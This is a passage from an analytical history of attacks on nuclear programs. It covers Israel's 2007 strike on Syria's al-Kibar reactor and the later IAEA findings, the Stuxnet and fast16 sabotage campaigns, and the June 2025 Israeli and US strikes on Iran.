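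Bush declined to strike the reactor himself. He told Olmert that he preferred diplomacy backed by a threat of force, to make Syria dismantle the reactor or permanently disable it before it started, according to Mosaic's *Lessons for the U.S. from Israel's 2007 Bombing* (2018). Olmert would not accept this. Bush then ordered his staff to drop the diplomatic plan and keep absolutely silent so that Israel could act, as Abrams recounts in an extract published by Daily Alert. US officials later insisted that Israel had neither asked for nor received a green light. They also said that Washington had shared intelligence with its partners but had not helped Israel with targeting.

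The American and Israeli governments agreed on nearly all the facts, but Bush wanted firm evidence of a weapons program before he would use force, while Israel considered the reactor itself sufficient reason. Tzipi Livni, then Israel's foreign minister, told Heller that ministers had asked whether Israel could live with a Syrian reactor and concluded that it could not. Israel was again applying the Begin Doctrine, though the case for doing so was stronger than at Osiraq because Syria had hidden the reactor and chosen a type well suited to making plutonium.

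Israel's threshold also left it less time to act. Its military expected the reactor to start toward the end of 2007, according to WGBH's *Israel Acknowledges Having Bombed A Suspected Syrian Nuclear Reactor In 2007* (2018). The Americans saw the pump house and pipeline finished in early August and concluded that they would see no further signs from outside before startup, although Syria probably still needed weeks or months of testing. If Israel had waited for evidence of a reprocessing plant, it might have had to bomb a running reactor beside the Euphrates.

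Israeli leaders disagreed about timing. Defense Minister Ehud Barak reportedly hesitated, and his quarrel with Olmert has influenced later accounts. *Red Light, Green Light*, a Hudson Institute review of a book by the Israeli journalist Yaakov Katz, reports that Olmert suspected Barak was waiting for an inquiry into the 2006 Lebanon war to force Olmert from office, and would then oversee the strike himself. Barak told Katz that Olmert was determined to attack and took little interest in the details.

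### Secrecy as a way to limit retaliation

Olmert feared that a strike would lead to war with Syria, so Israel planned to stay silent about it to make war less likely. The pre-mission briefing, which the military released in 2018, directed that the operation not be attributed to Israel. Gadi Eisenkot, who commanded Israel's northern front in 2007, said that everyone involved knew the raid could start a war. After the raid, Bush suggested announcing it. Olmert refused, Bush writes, because he did not want to corner Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, and force him to retaliate.

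Israel at first said nothing publicly about the raid, which allowed Assad to play down what had happened. After Osiraq, Begin had claimed credit at once and promised more such strikes. A similar announcement in 2007 would have left Assad to choose between retaliating and accepting a public humiliation. Assad also had his own reason to keep quiet, because he could not protest the loss of a reactor without admitting that he had hidden it from the IAEA. Three days after the raid, Syria complained to the United Nations that Israel had entered its airspace and dropped munitions, but it reported no casualties or damage and did not ask the Security Council to meet. Weeks later it described the target as an unfinished military building. On 2 October Israel confirmed that it had attacked in Syria, but did not disclose the target.

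The US government kept the strike secret for seven months, apart from briefing 22 members of Congress. A senior official said in April 2008 that earlier disclosure might have put Syria under great pressure to retaliate, and that this risk had since declined. The administration also hoped that publicity would push North Korea to give a fuller account of its nuclear dealings. Syria did not retaliate before or after the disclosure. It may have held back mainly because it expected to lose a war with Israel, so secrecy alone may not explain its restraint.

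The silence also gave Syria time to remove evidence. Workers covered the damaged reactor vessel with tarpaulins and took out equipment, often at night. On 10 October 2007 they blew up what remained of the building, and by the end of the month they had buried the site. The demolition briefly gave the Americans further proof, because satellites could see the exposed heavy concrete vessel and heat exchanger rooms, but no inspectors saw the site before it was buried.

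### The muted response and the IAEA investigation

Only Iran, Russia and North Korea criticized Israel publicly in the first days. The Arab League's secretary-general called the intrusion unacceptable, but most Arab governments were quiet. The Security Council discussed nonproliferation on 25 April 2008, the day after the US briefing, and did not mention the strike. It had unanimously condemned the Osiraq raid in 1981. Iraq had campaigned for that condemnation and could point to its record under inspection, whereas Syria had broken its safeguards agreement and barely protested. The lack of facts also gave other governments an excuse to say nothing. Lawyers disagree about whether such silence amounts to acceptance.

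Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director-general, objected more strongly. He complained that the United States had not given his agency its information promptly, and that Israel had undermined verification by bombing the building before inspectors could examine it. He later said he was "horrified" by how little protest there had been. He also criticized Syria, noting that its safeguards agreement required it to report any nuclear facility it planned to build, as VOA reported.

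ElBaradei was right that his inspectors could have used the American photographs as evidence to demand access to the building while it was still standing. But the request would have warned Syria that others knew about the reactor. Israel would have lost the element of surprise, and Syria might have stalled until the reactor was running.

Syria obstructed the investigation for years. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared, according to The Jerusalem Post. The agency's board found Syria in noncompliance with its safeguards obligations and referred the case to the Security Council, which took no action.

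Progress resumed in 2024, when Assad's government let inspectors take samples at three locations linked to al-Kibar. At one, they found many particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Some were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into oxide, a step toward making reactor fuel (Arms Control Association, 2025). Rebels overthrew Assad that December, and the new government later promised the IAEA unrestricted access.

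In a letter of 17 July 2026, Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about a previously undeclared site (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director-general, told reporters that inspectors had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material hidden there (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. About 55 tonnes was in fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*). A reactor of Yongbyon's size needs about 50 tonnes for a full load. The cache also included graphite (Stricker and Sharawi, 2026, *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past*).

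At al-Kibar itself, excavators uncovered cooling equipment that the IAEA judged consistent with a reactor. The agency also established that Syria had made the fuel domestically, which resolved a question about the fuel that US officials could not answer in 2008. The published findings do not date the fuel's manufacture, so they do not show how soon the reactor could have started.

US agencies had low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, and the missing step that troubled them most was reprocessing. The IAEA's report links another location to "planned reprocessing activities", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Evidence of such a plan strengthens Israel's reading of the reactor, although it is much weaker than evidence of an actual reprocessing plant would be, and the public findings include no sign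 of work on a bomb. Grossi called the reactor "almost completed" and very efficient at producing material for weapons, but he added that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged", according to Murphy (2026), in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted unanimously to end the investigation, according to diplomats cited in *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (Liechtenstein, 2026). At the same meeting, Iran's delegation to the IAEA (2026) again condemned Israel's attacks on Syria and asked for the "aggressor" to be held accountable. Excavation at the site continues. Pescali (2026) points out in *The UN buried Syria's nuclear noncompliance* that the agency has not explained the role of Syria's North Korean suppliers and that no UN panel remains to investigate it.

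### Whether the strike ended Syria's program

Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor or to have tried another route to a bomb. The French analyst Pierre Razoux told AFP that the program stopped in 2007 after the raid (Al-Monitor, 2026). On present evidence, the strike achieved more than the one on Osiraq, after which Iraq began a large secret enrichment program.

Dependence on foreign help probably explains much of the difference between Iraq and Syria. Iraq had its own scientists to redirect after 1981 and the money to buy equipment from several countries. Syria could make fuel but relied on North Korea for the reactor. To replace it, Syria would have needed North Korea's help again while Israel and the United States were watching both countries. North Korea did not stop helping immediately, since its advisers probably helped assess the damage. After April 2008, though, Syria also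 had to expect IAEA questions about any new site.

Assad kept 55 tonnes of fuel rods hidden after Israel destroyed the reactor, which makes it harder to say that he gave up his nuclear ambitions. He may have hoped to use the rods one day, but he may equally have kept them because he could not hand them over without admitting that he had built a reactor.

The civil war that broke out in Syria in 2011 would have made rebuilding extremely difficult even if Assad had wanted to try, but it cannot explain why Syria did not rebuild in the three and a half years between the raid and the first fighting. Without the strike, a reactor that started in early 2008 and ran well might have produced about 20 kg of plutonium by the time the war began, enough for perhaps four bombs. Syria would still have needed to build a reprocessing plant and design a weapon, so it is uncertain how close the reactor would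 have brought it to a bomb by 2011.

Islamic State militants later captured the area around al-Kibar. Amikam Norkin, who commanded Israel's air force in 2018, said this further vindicated the raid, and Abrams has made a similar argument about the wider dangers of a nuclear-armed Assad in a civil war. Militants seizing a reactor would be dangerous, but Israel could not have based its decision in 2007 on a war that began four years later. A Syria with a working reactor might also have fought that war differently, or faced foreign intervention sooner.

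Bush's diplomatic plan might also have stopped the reactor, but Israel attacked before it could be tried. Under the plan, Assad would have faced public exposure and a threat of American force while the building was still intact, and inspectors might have recovered the fuel almost two decades earlier. Assad might also have used the negotiations to gain time to finish the reactor.

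## The Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's centrifuges

Stuxnet was a computer worm that probably broke about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, in late 2009 and early 2010. An early version had reached Iran in the fall of 2007, around the time Israel bombed al-Kibar. Israel kept quiet about that raid, but Stuxnet's makers went further and tried to hide the attack even from Iran by making the damage look like ordinary equipment failure.

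### Who ordered the sabotage, and why

Press reports attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged it. Much of the public account comes from David Sanger of The New York Times, who reported on the operation in June 2012. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a control-systems specialist's technical analysis of the worm, estimates that Sanger found perhaps five to ten senior officials who were eager to boast about the operation. The national security law website Lawfare advised readers to presume that the facts in Sanger's reporting were accurate, but to be more careful with officials' accounts of their own motives.

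The journalist Kim Zetter, who wrote a history of Stuxnet, gives a timeline of the decision to use the worm in Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026). Iran suspended enrichment in November 2004 while it negotiated with European governments. The talks stalled in August 2005, and Iran announced it would start enriching uranium at Natanz. By November, the attackers had registered the domains they would later use to communicate with the worm. They tested it in the United States in early 2006, and President George W. Bush authorized the operation after seeing the results.

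Zetter writes that the operation was meant to slow enrichment long enough to bring Iran back to negotiations. Heading off an Israeli air strike is often cited as a second aim, but the public evidence for that is weaker. Zetter agreed in an interview with Marketplace (2014) that Stuxnet may have prevented a "kinetic war". Even if it did, that would not show that Bush approved the operation for this reason.

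Neither government has said what threshold of danger Iran had crossed. Begin could announce a doctrine after the Osiraq raid because he had admitted to it. A government that wants to keep an attack secret cannot publicly explain what provoked it, so other states cannot learn from the attack which activities to avoid.

Bush seems to have accepted weaker evidence for sabotage than he required for bombing al-Kibar. In 2007, the year he declined that strike, a US intelligence assessment found that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, although Israeli and German agencies believed it had resumed in 2005. The sabotage of Natanz, a plant that IAEA inspectors visited regularly, went ahead anyway.

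### How the worm reached Natanz and what it did there

The control systems at Natanz were not connected to the internet, so somebody had to carry the worm inside. Langner found that the first version could not spread by itself, so someone had to install it directly on a computer or pass on an infected file for an engineer to open. According to Zetter, a Dutch mole installed it on machines in Iran.

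The attackers appear to have lost this direct access later, because in 2009 they released a version that copied itself across local networks and onto USB sticks. They relied on contractors, whose computers were easier to infect than the plant's and who would eventually connect their equipment to its control systems. The worm logged the machines it passed through. Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014) reports that researchers used this log to identify five initial victims and concluded that every infection had started outside the plant.

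Iran's IR-1 centrifuge was easy to sabotage discreetly because it already broke often. It was based on a European design from the late 1960s and early 1970s that the Pakistani trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen. Iran coped with the failures by building thousands of spares and adding a protection system that shut valves around a failing centrifuge while the rest of the cascade kept running. Other valves released gas if the pressure rose too high.

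The first version of Stuxnet took over this protection system. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the operators saw nothing wrong. While the loop played, it closed valves so that uranium gas kept entering the cascades but could not leave. The rising pressure put extra stress on the rotors, and the worm ended the attack before the damage became catastrophic. It closed valves in only six of the 18 cascades in a module, one of the plant's large blocks. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), the attack could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

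The 2009 version changed the rotors' speed instead. An IR-1 normally spins at about 63,000 revolutions per minute. The worm commanded the motors to run at 84,600 for fifteen minutes and then restored normal operation. About a month later, it commanded them to slow almost to a stop and speed back up over fifty minutes. A rotor vibrates as it passes through certain speeds while slowing down or speeding up, and the vibration can break it each time. The motors may not have had time to reach the commanded extremes, but they could still have reached speeds high enough to destroy a rotor.

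Langner found the replayed readings only in the pressure attack, although many accounts describe them as part of the speed attack. During the speed attack the worm suspended the plant's control program, so any display that relied on that program would have kept showing the last speed it had received. Because the speed hardly varies in normal operation, a frozen number would have looked right. Langner thinks experienced engineers would eventually have seen through this cruder disguise. Staff in the hall might also have heard the machines slow down.

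Langner argues that the attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once but chose to shorten the machines' working lives instead. A sudden mass failure would have led Iranian engineers to the cause, so the need for secrecy limited how much damage the attackers could do at any one time. A mass failure would also have achieved little, because in the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges operating and another 5,000 in reserve.

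### Broken centrifuges and rising output

The estimate of 1,000 broken centrifuges comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), and is based on the IAEA's regular counts of the machines at Natanz. In November 2009 Iran had 8,692 centrifuges installed there. By the end of January 2010 it had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in module A26, disconnecting a total of 1,804 centrifuges. The paper concludes that Iran replaced about 1,000 machines, presumably because they had broken. Officials close to the IAEA put the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year, which for a plant of this size would mean at most about 220 failures in three months.

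The worm's code also suggests that its target was the IR-1. It contains a normal motor frequency of 1,064 hertz, almost exactly the IR-1's, and a maximum close to the speed at which the rotor would fly apart. But the evidence that Stuxnet caused these failures is circumstantial. Albright and his coauthors could not confirm that Natanz used the types of motor power supply the worm looked for, and a batch of badly made centrifuges might also have failed together. The Iran Primer's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* lists shortages of good parts as another possible cause.

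Iranian officials confirmed an attack but played it down. In November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said that Iran had caught the virus before it could do any harm. Six days later President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said that hostile software had created problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". Both men had reasons to minimize the damage, so Ahmadinejad's admission is more credible than Salehi's denial.

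Enriched uranium output rose during the same months. NPEC, a US nonproliferation research group, calculated that Iran produced 78 kg of low-enriched uranium a month between late November 2009 and late January 2010, 37% more than before. The IAEA verified that Natanz had made 1,808 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride by 22 November 2009, and IAEA (2010) gives a total of 3,135 kg by 17 October 2010, an increase equivalent to about 83 kg of uranium a month. By early 2011 the rate was about 90 kg a month, which *What Cyber Attack?* (Jones, 2011) put at 60% above the 2009 level.

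Output could rise while centrifuges broke because most of the machines Iran disconnected had not been enriching anything. In November 2009, 12 of the 18 cascades in A26 were spinning without uranium, and the other six kept enriching through the winter. Operators may also have replaced broken machines in the working cascades first. Output is therefore a poor measure of how many centrifuges Stuxnet broke, but a good measure of how quickly Iran was accumulating material it could enrich further for a bomb.

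### How much time the attackers gained

Skeptics of Stuxnet's effectiveness start from Iran's output figures. Ivanka Barzashka, then at King's College London, argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the evidence of damage was inconclusive and that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed. She also suggested that Stuxnet helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that its engineers would otherwise have missed. After the worm was discovered, Iran installed more centrifuges and enriched uranium to higher levels, as summarized in Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013).

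The political scientist Jon Lindsay assessed the damage similarly in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013). In a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, he wrote that the worm at best caused "only a temporary slow-down" in the rate of enrichment. Cato adds that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold, from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013.

These figures show that Stuxnet did not stop Iran, but not how much Iran would have produced without it. Barzashka's claim of a net benefit to Iran is harder to support than her doubts about the damage, because Iran might have expanded its program and improved its security anyway.

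The number of working centrifuges is better evidence that the sabotage mattered. In August 2009 Iran was feeding uranium into 28 cascades at Natanz, or 4,592 centrifuges. By the end of January 2010 it was feeding only 23 cascades, and in late August the number was still 23. It passed the earlier level only around November 2010, when it was feeding 4,816 centrifuges. So Natanz went about fifteen months with no net growth in working centrifuges, although thousands more were already in place. According to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), Albright and his coauthors called the effect "significant" in a later analysis but accepted that Iran's stockpile had continued to grow.

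Some of this pause probably had other causes. Iran was already taking cascades out of production in the summer of 2009, months before the mass disconnection, and its centrifuges were still performing poorly long after the worm was discovered. *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) found that output had risen again, but the number of machines needed to produce it had risen disproportionately. Stuxnet may have added to problems that would have held Iran back anyway.

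Langner estimates that Stuxnet set Iran back two years, which is hard to reconcile with the output figures unless Iran would otherwise have expanded very quickly. He adds that Iranian engineers wasted time on breakdowns they could not explain and may have lost faith in their own abilities, harm that centrifuge counts don't measure. Zetter thinks the worm kept doing this kind of harm after its discovery, because any later glitch might have been sabotage. Both claims are plausible, but neither provides a way to measure the lost time.

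The evidence best fits a delay of up to about a year in expanding the plant, with little or no delay in building up the stockpile. Even that delay could have been useful to governments that wanted time for negotiations. The sabotage also left IAEA inspectors in place, whereas Iraq's nuclear work moved out of their sight after the Osiraq strike. Iran had started building a secret enrichment plant at Fordow, near Qom, by September 2009, before anyone had publicly identified Stuxnet, so the worm's exposure cannot explain that decision.

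### Sabotage as an alternative to bombing

Langner writes that, compared with an air strike, cyber sabotage does not endanger the attacker's own forces, causes less collateral damage, and is "dirt cheap". A Belfer Center policy brief disputes the last point, concluding that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. Langner's own analysis gives some reasons for the high cost. He believes the attackers must have tested the worm on a working copy of an Iranian cascade, filled with real uranium gas. They also needed details of the plant's equipment that the IAEA did not have.

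Lindsay concludes that cyber attacks like Stuxnet mostly make strong states slightly stronger, because weaker states struggle with the complexity. He also finds cyber options most attractive "when deterrence is intact". Stuxnet fits this description because it let the attackers damage a plant they could have bombed only at the risk of open war.

The attackers could not fully control the worm after releasing it. In 2010 VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, found the 2009 version and alerted the rest of the industry. By then the worm had spread far beyond Iran and, according to Langner, infected roughly 100,000 computers. He thinks contractors carried it to their other clients and remote connections between company networks took it abroad, and he rejects the popular story that a programming error let it escape from Natanz. The worm sabotaged only equipment that matched its target,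 so it did little harm to most infected computers, though Zetter reports that some crashed.

Langner also found that the attackers had no technical way to remove the worm from controllers at Natanz. They could still send new instructions to some infected computers until August 2010, when Iran blocked communications with their servers. A government that wanted to call off the sabotage because negotiations had resumed would therefore have had to warn Iran, which was a drawback for a weapon meant to buy time for diplomacy.

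Anyone could study the code once researchers had published their analyses. Albright and his coauthors warned in December 2010 that hostile states might feel justified in attacking American power grids, perhaps with a modified version of the worm. The American analyst James Lewis thought such fears exaggerated how new the worm was (*In Defense of Stuxnet*, 2012). He pointed out that militaries had used cyber attacks since the 1990s and that not every act of sabotage is an act of war.

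### Iran's response

No state claimed responsibility for Stuxnet. Salehi blamed "Westerners", but Iran never formally claimed that it had suffered an armed attack. The Tallinn Manual, a later study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its legal experts disagreed about whether Stuxnet was one. As with Syria after al-Kibar, the attacker's silence made it easier for Iran to play down the damage. An angry complaint would also have drawn attention to how vulnerable the program was.

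Iran's restraint may have been temporary. In August 2012 malware called Shamoon wiped tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, and US officials blamed Iran. In 2016 the US Justice Department charged seven Iranians over a campaign that repeatedly knocked American banks' websites offline between 2011 and 2013. Stuxnet gave Iran a motive for such attacks, but so did the sanctions Western governments were tightening at the time. If these attacks were retaliation, they mainly hit companies that had no part in sabotaging Natanz.

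### The fast16 malware

Stuxnet may have been part of a wider campaign. In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne described fast16, a sabotage program from 2005 that interfered with high-precision calculation software (The Hacker News, 2026). The following month Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed that the malware altered the results of two commercial programs that engineers use to simulate physical events such as car crashes and explosions. It acted only on simulations of high explosives compressing a very dense material, and Symantec concluded that the attackers were targeting simulated nuclear detonations.

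The link between fast16 and Iran is an inference. Albright told Zetter that the date, the focus on uranium and the access the attackers needed point to Iran, though he could not rule out North Korea or Syria. Symantec does not name a country as the target or the attacker. Zetter suspects the United States, Israel or an ally, partly because a leaked US National Security Agency tool contains a reference to fast16. She also disputes the common description of fast16 as a forerunner of Stuxnet, since developers were working on both in 2005.

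Fast16 gave engineers false results without damaging any equipment. Those results might have led them to change a sound design or keep looking for a fault that did not exist. Fast16 also spread within the target's network, so repeating the calculation on another computer there could produce the same wrong answer. This makes it a closer precedent than Stuxnet for proposals to sabotage AI training covertly.

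Albright thinks the sabotage could have been very disruptive, wasting the engineers' time and lowering their morale. Symantec is less sure how the engineers reacted, because an expert might have noticed that the altered figures did not fit the rest of the simulation. The attackers seem to have added support for an older version of the software after a newer one, which may mean the engineers had gone back to the older version when their results looked wrong. If so, they had noticed a problem but blamed the software. Nobody has published evidence of how much time they lost.

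## The Israeli and US strikes on Iran in June 2025

Fifteen years after Stuxnet, Israel and the United States attacked Iran's enrichment program openly. Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025, American bombers joined on 22 June, and a ceasefire stopped the fighting on 24 June. Osiraq and al-Kibar were each a single reactor destroyed in one raid, whereas Iran had several large plants, some deep underground, and fired back. US intelligence agencies publicly disagreed with Israel and with their own president about whether Iran was trying to build a bomb.

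### The program on 12 June 2025

Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges in three declared enrichment plants, compared with about 9,000 at Natanz when Stuxnet struck. Two of the plants were at Natanz. The larger enriched uranium to 5%, and the pilot plant beside it also made small amounts at 60%. The third plant was under a mountain at Fordow.

Fordow made about nine-tenths of Iran's new 60% uranium between early February and mid-May 2025, using at most 350 centrifuges for the final step. Iran had increased production there in December 2024, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 31 May. Operators began feeding two of Fordow's cascades with uranium already enriched to 20%, instead of 5%, which raised output to more than 34 kg a month.

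At Isfahan, Iran had a plant for converting uranium from one chemical form to another, and tunnels where it stored enriched material. The plant included equipment for making uranium metal, the form needed for a bomb. The equipment was ready to run, but inspectors found in mid-May that Iran had not yet put any nuclear material into it.

The IAEA estimated in its next report that on 13 June Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, up 32.3 kg from four weeks earlier, along with 184.1 kg enriched to 20% and about six tonnes enriched to 5%. Inspectors had visited Fordow on 10 June and the Natanz pilot plant on 11 June, so the agency knew the contents of the declared plants well, even though it had lost track of centrifuge manufacturing in 2021.

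On 12 June the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The board's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), cites "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material connected with three sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. All three had been part of a secret program that Iran ran until the early 2000s. Iran kept leftover material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018, then moved it, and the IAEA did not know where. The board therefore found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons.

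The finding was serious, but it concerned old work that Iran had never explained. Two weeks earlier, the IAEA had reported "no credible indications" of an ongoing, undeclared, structured nuclear program, a point that the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* calls critical. The board also stressed its support for a diplomatic solution, "including the talks between the United States and Iran", and did not recommend force.

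Those talks had begun on 12 April, with Oman mediating. President Donald Trump had proposed them in a March letter to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and had indicated that he would use force if they failed. By June the prospects looked bleak, according to the American legal scholar Galbraith's *United States Bombs Iran’s Nuclear Facilities* (2025). The main dispute was whether Iran could continue enriching uranium at all. Iran had turned down an American offer but was preparing a counterproposal, and a sixth round was due in Oman on 15 June, according to Alfapress.

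Iran responded to the board's finding by telling the IAEA, in letters dated 12 June, that it would open a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and install faster centrifuges at Fordow. The agency arranged to inspect the new plant on 13 June, but Israel attacked before the inspection.

### Capability, time and intent

The Israeli and US governments agreed about most of Iran's capabilities. General Michael Kurilla, the head of US Central Command, told senators on 10 June that Iran could make its first 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in roughly a week, and enough for up to ten weapons in three weeks. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said in the speech announcing the attack that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs (Netanyahu, 2025, *Operation Rising Lion*).

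Estimates of the time to a usable weapon seemed much further apart, largely because they referred to different kinds of weapon. Netanyahu said that Iran could produce a nuclear weapon within a year, perhaps within a few months. US intelligence put Iran up to three years away from a weapon it could deliver to a target of its choosing, according to Lillis and Cohen's CNN article *Israel says Iran was racing toward a nuclear weapon*. Such a weapon requires a warhead small and sturdy enough for a missile. For a crude device, the independent experts in FactCheck.org's *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability* estimated several months, close to Netanyahu's range. However, Central Command did think Iran could move faster than the civilian agencies expected.

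Israel and the US intelligence agencies disagreed about Iran's intent. On 25 March Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, presented the joint assessment of 18 intelligence organizations to a Senate committee. It said that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that Khamenei had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003 (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared*, 2025). She also warned that Iran's enriched uranium stockpile was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons, and that Iranians were discussing such weapons in public more openly than they had for decades.

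Israel claimed that the weapons work had resumed. On the day of the attack, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said that senior Iranian scientists were secretly developing every component of a bomb, and that this work had accelerated in recent months (IDF, 2025, *Information on the Iranian Nuclear Project*). The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, relayed an Israeli Army Radio correspondent's report that Iran had formed a "weapons group" in the months after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. According to the report, the group was at an "experimental stage" and had tested components successfully.

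Outsiders could not check these claims. Davenport (2025) points out in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* that neither Israel nor the United States presented intelligence showing that Iran had decided to build a weapon. Grossi, the IAEA's director-general, told CNN on 17 June that his agency had no proof of a systematic effort to move to a weapon.

The disagreement may have been partly about what counts as a decision to build a bomb. Scientists can test components without an order to assemble a weapon, so that their leaders could have one sooner if they wanted it. According to Galbraith, US intelligence reports at the start of 2025 already described Iran as exploring a quicker, cruder weapon but not having made a final decision to build one. If Israel had found more work of this kind, its intelligence and Gabbard's testimony could both have been accurate. An IDF spokesman called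 the experiments "unequivocal proof" that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons in the near future (Defrin, 2025, *Press Briefing by IDF Spokesperson, BG Effie Defrin*). The US agencies, however, were watching for a decision by Khamenei.

Trump sided with Israel. *Trump dismisses Gabbard's testimony on Iran nukes* (Axios, 2025) reports that when reporters reminded him of the testimony on 17 June, he replied, "I don't care what she said", and insisted that Iran was "very close" to having a weapon. On 20 June, when a reporter asked what intelligence he had that Iran was building a weapon, he said that his intelligence community was wrong. Gabbard maintained that she and the president agreed, and an official in her office explained that a country can be very close to a bomb without building one. That is true of capability, but the question Trump answered on 20 June was about whether Iran was building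 a weapon.

Vice President JD Vance defended both of them by saying that a lot had changed since March. Netanyahu said that Israel had shared with Washington "absolutely clear" intelligence about a secret plan. If so, that intelligence does not seem to have changed the American assessment. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, told FactCheck.org that as of the previous week, US intelligence agencies still believed Iran had not decided to build a weapon.

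The US government's formal justification avoided the dispute. The United States Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025) cites Iran's capability, namely enrichment beyond what civilian power requires, and infers intent from Iran's record. It argues that after decades of Iranian attacks and threats, there was "no basis to believe" Iran's claims of peaceful intentions. It does not mention secret weapons work or give a date by which Iran might have had a bomb.

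Israel justified its strikes by citing Iran's nuclear capability, claiming that Iran was doing weapons work, and arguing that time was running out. Trump's case rested mainly on Iran's capability and his distrust of its leaders. He attacked although his agencies had assessed that Iran was not building a weapon, whereas George W. Bush had refused to bomb al-Kibar in 2007 because his agencies had low confidence that Syria had a weapons program. In March 2026, during a later war with Iran, a senator asked Gabbard whether the agencies had seen an imminent nuclear threat. She answered that only the president could determine what was imminent (ABC News, 2026).

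### Why Israel attacked in June

The IDF said Iran was "approaching the point of no return", citing its growing stock of enriched uranium, the number of its fortified underground sites, and the weapons work. Defense Minister Israel Katz said that if Israel missed this moment, it would "have no way to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons" (JNS, *Defense Minister Katz*).

In 1981 Begin wanted to destroy the Osiraq reactor before it was fueled. No comparable event was due in Iran in June 2025. Iran's uranium stock had been growing for years, and Fordow was already too deep for Israel's bombs. Israel's letter to the Security Council, signed by Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar, refers to a "critical development" in the weapons program but does not identify it (Danon, 2025, *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*).

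Israel may have believed that Iran was nearing a point of no return, but June was also an unusually good time to attack for reasons that had little to do with how close Iran was to a bomb. Gabbard had testified in March that the Gaza conflict had degraded Iran's defenses and its allied armed groups. The IDF spokesman, Effie Defrin, said that recent breakthroughs let the air force strike at very long distances, and that Israel had acted at its "highest level of operational readiness". Galbraith writes that Israel had apparently planned the attack long before, and had held back because of the US–Iran talks and in the hope of American support.

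Israel described Iran's ballistic missiles as a danger alongside its nuclear work. In his letter, Sa'ar also claimed that Iran planned to produce 10,000 of them within three years, and recalled that it had fired hundreds at Israel in April and October 2024. Defrin said their number alone made them an existential threat. This makes June 2025 a less pure example of a strike on a nuclear program than Osiraq or al-Kibar, because Israel would have had some reason to attack even if Iran had stopped enriching uranium.

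### The attacks and Iran's retaliation

On the first night, 200 Israeli fighter jets dropped more than 330 munitions on over 100 targets, by Defrin's count. The strikes killed the chief of staff of Iran's armed forces and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, and hit air defenses, missile sites and the enrichment complex at Natanz. Israel claimed to have killed 11 nuclear scientists by the end of the war, while Davenport says more than a dozen died in the opening attacks. In 1981 and 2007 Israel had only one reactor to destroy each time, but in Iran it also tried to kill people who knew how to rebuild.

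Over the following days Israel bombed several buildings at Isfahan, and other strikes hit workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan that made centrifuge parts. Israel also bombed an unfinished heavy-water reactor at Khondab, near Arak. The reactor contained no nuclear material, and Iran had expected to start it in 2026, so Israel again destroyed a reactor before startup. The IAEA found no sign of an attack on the Tehran Research Reactor, which holds used fuel, and the IAEA's list of damaged sites does not include the power reactor at Bushehr. Bombing either could have released far more radioactivity than bombing a centrifuge hall.

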